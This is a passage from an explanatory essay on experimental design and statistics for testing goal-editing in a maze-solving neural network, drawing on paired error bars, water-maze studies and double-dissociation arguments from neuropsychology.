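But both mice ran in the same mazes, and a maze that is hard for one is probably hard for the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends using this overlap when comparing two language models on the same questions. For each layout i, let dᵢ be the unedited mouse's score minus the edited mouse's, where success scores 1 and failure 0. Then

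SE = √[Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1))]

where d̄ is the average difference and n is the number of layouts. Layouts that both mice solve, or that both fail, have a difference of zero. The precision therefore depends on how many layouts only one of them solves.

| Solved only by the unedited mouse | Solved only by the edited mouse | Standard error | 95% interval for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 20 | 3.5 points | −2.8 to 10.8 |
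| 14 | 6 | 2.2 points | −0.4 to 8.4 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.7 points | 0.6 to 7.4 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.4 points | 1.3 to 6.7 |

Every row has the same success rates, 88% and 84%. The top row is roughly what we would expect if the two mice's results were unrelated, so pairing gains nothing there. In the bottom row, the edited mouse never solves a layout that the unedited one fails, and the evidence for some loss is fairly good. Readers can't recover these counts from the two percentages, so researchers should publish them. With counts this small, an exact test is safer than the interval. It gives a p-value of about 0.04 for 10 against 2 and about 0.12 for 14 against 6.

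In the 14-against-6 case, a study would need around 480 layouts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 4-point loss. Running each mouse several times per layout also reduces the standard error. If the edit lowered success by 4 points on every layout, ten runs per layout would bring the standard error down to 1.1 points or less.

For the maze network, there is an even better option. Miller suggests that when a language model answers in a single token, researchers can use the probability it gives the correct answer instead of sampling answers. A mouse without memory allows something similar over a whole route. Let uₖ(s) be the probability that a mouse on square s reaches N within k moves. Then

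uₖ(s) = Σ π(a | s) uₖ₋₁(sₐ)

where the sum runs over the possible actions and sₐ is the square that action a leads to. The value is always 1 on N, and u₀ is 0 everywhere else. (If the run ends when the mouse touches cheese on O, the value there is always 0.) Repeating the calculation 200 times gives the exact chance of success within 200 moves, which leaves only the variation between layouts.

Always taking the most probable move would also remove the randomness between runs, but it can make the comparison noisier. Miller gives a similar example, where always choosing a model's most likely answer triples the variance between questions.

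The layouts also have to be independent. If a researcher made the 200 by rotating and reflecting 25 originals, as Bush and colleagues did for some of their Sokoban levels, the agent might succeed on all eight versions of an original or fail on all eight. In the worst case, a standard error of 2.2 points would become 6.3. Miller found that accounting for related questions made the standard error up to three times larger on real language model tests.

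The 24- and 30-point losses are much clearer. Even without pairing, their intervals are roughly 15 to 33 and 21 to 39 points. But the 6-point gap between them has a standard error of about 8 points, so these results wouldn't establish that the rival goal matters more than the incomplete goal signal. A researcher could analyse all four conditions together with a repeated-measures model of the kind described in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026). With only two conditions, this model is equivalent to the paired test.

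### Why the split depends on the order of comparison

Splitting the 58 points into 4, 24 and 30 assumes that the causes have additive effects, but a rival goal may do little harm when the mouse is strongly attracted to N and a great deal when the attraction is weak.

To check this, the researcher can reverse the order of the last two changes, putting cheese on O first and then removing it from N. Suppose the edited mouse takes the detour to N in 75% of mazes with cheese on both squares. The rival then lowers the rate by 84 − 75 = 9 points, and the incomplete goal signal lowers it by 75 − 30 = 45. In the original order, they lowered it by 30 and 24 points, respectively.

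Both orders are valid. The rival accounts for a loss of 9 points when there is real cheese on N and 30 points when the edit alone has to attract the mouse. Averaging the two orders gives 19.5 points for the rival and 34.5 for the signal, but reporting both is more informative because together they suggest that a better edit might remove much of both losses. The maze network never saw two pieces of cheese in training, so the unedited mouse should also be tested in mazes with two pieces.

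The effect of damage is harder to measure at another point in the order, because nobody can remove the damage while keeping the edit's target signal. The design measures it while both the cheese and the edit attract the mouse to N. If damage matters more when that attraction is weak, the 4-point estimate understates its contribution to the failures with cheese on O.

The shares also depend on the scale. In points, damage accounts for 7% of the total loss, the incomplete goal signal for 41% and the rival for 52%. Alternatively, each change preserves a fraction of the previous successes, namely 84/88, 60/84 and 30/60. The logarithms of these fractions add up, and on that scale the shares are 4%, 31% and 64%. The split is therefore better treated as a description of these four conditions than as a measurement of how much of each cause is inside the network.

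### Mild damage on harder routes

The design has a serious problem because detours are harder than direct routes. If the edit slightly reduced the mouse's general ability, the loss might go unnoticed on direct routes but cause many failures on detours. A researcher could then mistake it for harm to something specific to detours, or for a change to only the mouse's immediate moves.

Neuropsychologists face the same problem when they study brain damage. A patient who does very badly on one task and almost normally on another shows what they call a single dissociation. Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, explain why this pattern doesn't show that the tasks use different systems. For example, many people can walk normally but hardly run, because running demands more of the same legs and lungs.

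We can use a simple model to estimate how much this could matter in the maze. Suppose the mouse has to make a certain number of correct choices on a direct route and k times as many on a detour, with the same chance of getting each one right. The unedited rates imply k = ln 0.88 / ln 0.96, or about 3.1. If every later change only made all choices less reliable, the direct-route rate would be the detour rate to the power 1/k.

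| Condition | Detour, observed | Direct route, predicted | Direct route, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, cheese on N | 84% | 95% | 95% |
| Edited, no cheese | 60% | 85% | 90% |
| Edited, cheese on O | 30% | 68% | 82% |
| Edited, cheese on N (second example) | 35% | 72% | 95% |

On this model, the 4-point loss is no more specific to detours than we would expect from mild general damage. The 19 extra points lost when the cheese disappears also become weak evidence of shallow retargeting, because the direct-route rate is only 5 points above the prediction. Even that gap could be sampling error, since it would disappear if the unedited mouse's true success rate on direct routes were 97.5% instead of 96%. That difference is about one standard error, and it would raise the prediction from 85% to 90%.

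The direct routes are too easy to settle the matter, because small errors in scores near 100% change the prediction a lot. Tests on people can have a similar problem. *Meta-analysis of Face Perception in Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders* combined 282 measurements of how much worse patients did than other people on tasks involving faces. The deficit was 0.57 standard deviations on tasks where scores were close to the maximum and 0.68 on the others, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.069).

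In the second example, a uniform loss of reliability can't explain the pattern, because the mouse does much better on direct routes than the model predicts. A loss with a threshold could explain it. For example, if an edit reduced the longest route an agent could plan from 12 squares to seven, five-move direct routes would be unaffected and nine-move detours would fail. Taufeeque and colleagues' Sokoban network already had such a threshold on zig-zag levels, without any edit.

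### Hidden and visible platforms

Research on rats illustrates how hard it is to rule out mild general damage. In the Morris water maze, a rat swims in a pool of cloudy water until it finds a platform to stand on. Richard Morris and colleagues reported in 1982 that rats with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in spatial memory, were badly impaired at finding a platform hidden just below the surface. *Aniracetam Does Not Alter Cognitive and Affective Behavior in Adult C57BL/6J Mice* recounts that these rats had no difficulty finding a visible one.

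The visible platform has the same purpose as a direct route. A rat that reaches it can swim and wants to get out of the water, so neither an inability to swim nor a lack of motivation can explain why it fails to find the hidden platform. But Morris (2008) says in *Morris water maze*, an overview of the method, that it is unclear how sensitive this control is, and describes it as a first check for gross abnormalities.

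Prusky, West and Douglas (2000), in *Reduced visual acuity impairs place but not cued learning*, showed that a visible-platform test can miss a real visual problem. They raised rats without patterned vision during a critical period, which made their eyesight about 27% less sharp. These rats were significantly worse at learning where a hidden platform was, although they eventually found it as quickly as the others. They had no measurable difficulty with a visible platform. A researcher could easily have mistaken the effect of slightly poor eyesight for a problem with spatial learning.

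A more demanding vision test can help distinguish poor eyesight from impaired learning. Earlier visual tests in the pool detected only gross disturbances, so *Visual discrimination learning in the water maze* describes a training procedure that measures how sharply a rat can see. *Visual acuity in the water maze* reports using such a test with scopolamine, a drug that impairs spatial learning. A dose of 0.2 milligrams per kilogram impaired learning in the water maze without affecting eyesight, while ten times as much severely impaired eyesight. Poor vision is therefore an unlikely explanation for the rats' difficulty at the lower dose.

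Drugs that block NMDA receptors, which help strengthen connections between neurons, had impaired learning in the water maze, and many researchers concluded that spatial learning needed these receptors. Two experiments published in 1995 challenged that conclusion. In one, *Spatial Learning without NMDA Receptor-Dependent Long-Term Potentiation*, Saucier and Cain (1995) first taught rats the general requirements of the task without teaching them anything about location. The rats then learned the platform's location normally under the drug, even though it completely blocked the strengthening of connections in the part of the hippocampus they measured.

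In the other experiment, rats that had already learned one water maze showed almost no deficit when they learned a different one under another such drug. Non-spatial training didn't prevent the deficit. The results of the two experiments therefore conflict on what kind of experience is enough, perhaps because the drugs or the training differed. But in both, the apparent deficit depended on what the rats had learned beforehand. *Hippocampal NMDA receptors are important for behavioural inhibition* takes the results with spatial training as evidence that rats don't need these receptors in the hippocampus to navigate.

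Experience could matter for detour tests in a similar way, because the maze network never encountered a loop in training. An edit might make it worse at handling unfamiliar mazes without harming its route-finding, which would look like a loss specific to detours. To check this, a researcher could train the network on mazes with loops, make the edit again and repeat the four conditions. If the damage disappeared, the original edit had probably harmed the network's handling of unfamiliar mazes. The extra training would also change the network, so the researcher would have to confirm that the new edit redirected the mouse as effectively as the original had.

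Later work divided the hidden-platform deficit further. *Rats with fimbria-fornix lesions display a place response in a swimming pool* (Whishaw, Cassel and Jarrard, 1995) reports that rats with damage to a fibre tract connected to the hippocampus could know where the platform was despite their trouble getting there. Morris describes almost the reverse in rats whose hippocampus was temporarily inactivated after training. They still concentrated their search, but in the wrong places. An edited mouse that fails a detour could have either problem, which is another reason to record where each run goes.

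### What a double dissociation would add

A double dissociation requires two opposite patterns. In Chater and Ganis's example, someone with a broken leg can throw but not run, and someone with a broken arm can run but not throw. Edited mice might show the following pattern.

| Edit | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| First edit | 95% | 35% |
| Second edit | 60% | 80% |

Mild general damage can't explain this. Suppose success on both routes depends on a single ability r, and more r never makes the mouse worse at either. The mouse does better on direct routes with the first edit, so that edit must leave it with more r than the second does. But it does better on detours with the second edit, which requires the opposite. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* (Schmidt and Biafora, 2023) proves the same result for any two measures that depend on one quantity in this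 way.

The proof doesn't show that the second quantity is a separate ability to take detours. In the small maze, an edit that pushes the mouse right helps it on the direct route and hinders it on the detour, which begins by going up. An edit that pushes it up does the opposite. These two edits could produce the table above without affecting the mouse's route-finding. Testing rotated and mirrored layouts would reveal whether the edits only push the mouse in a fixed direction.

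Simulations that David Plaut published in 1995 give another, more general reason for caution. His network translated written words into meanings and then into sounds. Damaging the connections from spelling mainly harmed its reading of abstract words, and damaging the connections that refined the meanings mainly harmed its reading of concrete words, even though the network had no separate part for either kind. According to *Commentary on Thomas*, the concrete words had more features of meaning, so they benefited more from the refining connections and depended less on the connections from spelling.

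In *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) repeated the test in a simpler network with only two sets of connections. They trained ten versions and made ten copies of each, then removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. When they damaged the connections from spelling to meaning, most of the 100 copies became worse at abstract words than at concrete ones, but at every level of damage, some copies showed the opposite pattern. Damage to the connections within the meaning layer caused disproportionate harm only to concrete words.

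So random variation can produce both halves of a double dissociation, even when all the damage is in one place. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* makes a similar argument from another network, in which the apparent dissociations were the two ends of a bell curve. A researcher who tries 100 edits and reports only the two most contrasting ones could easily mislead readers. Researchers should choose the edits in advance or publish the results for all of them.

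Damage that disables one task but not another can also wrongly suggest that each task has its own component. Chater and Ganis systematically damaged a simple memory circuit that could either repeat its input continuously or store one item. Five kinds of damage disabled only repetition, nine disabled only storage and 16 disabled both. The circuit's main parts were nevertheless involved in both tasks.

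Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, argues that much of the disagreement over Plaut's result is about the word "module". The two places Plaut damaged contribute to different degrees to the two kinds of word, whether or not they are called modules. Very small networks can also produce misleading dissociations, because individual units matter too much. But Bullinaria did produce a strong double dissociation in a network without specialised parts, by carefully balancing the regularity and frequency of the training items and using two types of damage.

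In a detour test, a reliable double dissociation that persists when the mazes are rotated would rule out a single general loss as the whole explanation. It wouldn't show that the agent has a separate component for detours, but a researcher can reject the difficulty objection without showing that.

### Direct routes as hard as the detours

A second edit with the opposite effect may be hard to find. A more practical solution is to replace the easy direct routes with ones as hard for the unedited mouse as the detours. The psychologists Chapman and Chapman proposed something similar in 1973 for studies of cognitive deficits. They advised matching tasks on reliability and on the average, spread and distribution of difficulty, all measured only in unimpaired people.

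In the maze, the researcher would choose routes from a large pool of layouts that have no block. These routes would have about as many moves and turns as the detours, and the unedited mouse would reach cheese on N about 88% of the time on them. The baseline would again need new runs, separate from those used to choose the routes.

Suppose the four conditions then give these results:

| Condition | Matched direct route | Detour |
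|---|---|---|
| Unedited, cheese on N | 88% | 88% |
| Edited, cheese on N | 85% | 84% |
| Edited, no cheese | 78% | 60% |
| Edited, cheese on O | 50% | 30% |

The extra losses on detours are now 1, 17 and 2 points, down from 3, 19 and 22. Adding the edit causes a small loss that is almost the same on both kinds of route, as expected from general damage. Removing the cheese still does much more harm on detours. Even without pairing, the interval for that extra loss is roughly 6 to 28 points, which supports shallow retargeting.

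The rival goal causes a drop of 28 points on the matched direct routes and 30 on the detours, so it seems to interfere with any long walk to N, whether or not there is a block. This would fit Mini and colleagues' finding that the mouse was less likely to pursue cheese that was more steps away.

Matched routes would also help in the second example, where the edited mouse completes only 35% of the detours to cheese on N. If its success on matched direct routes also fell to around 35%, general damage would be the natural explanation. If it stayed near 88%, the edit would have harmed something more specific or would be holding the mouse against the block.

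Two kinds of route can have equal success rates but differ in their sensitivity to damage. An average of 88% could mean that the mouse has an 88% chance on every layout, or that it always solves 176 layouts and never solves the other 24. Slight damage might lower every success rate in the first case and change nothing in the second. This is why the Chapmans recommended matching the whole distribution, but even that may not be enough. In the simulations in *Limitations of true score variance to measure discriminating power* (2010), a standard statistic for judging how well a test separates people of different ability explained only about 10% of the variation.

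The mouse may also fail the two kinds of route for different reasons. On a long direct route, it might ignore distant cheese and go to the corner. On a detour, it might fail to turn away from N at the first step. An edit could affect one weakness and not the other, even though the rate was 88% on both kinds of route beforehand.

Matching the routes more closely removes some of these differences, but it eventually removes the contrast with the detour too. A winding corridor that starts by leading away from N requires the same first step as a detour, so a mouse whose edit simply pushes it towards N would fail on both. The matched results would then look like general damage, even if the mouse's route-finding was intact. A researcher could include two sets of matched routes, one that starts towards N and one that starts away from it. If the edited mouse did well on the first set but badly on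 the second set and the detours, route difficulty would be a poor explanation, and the problem would probably be moving away from N.
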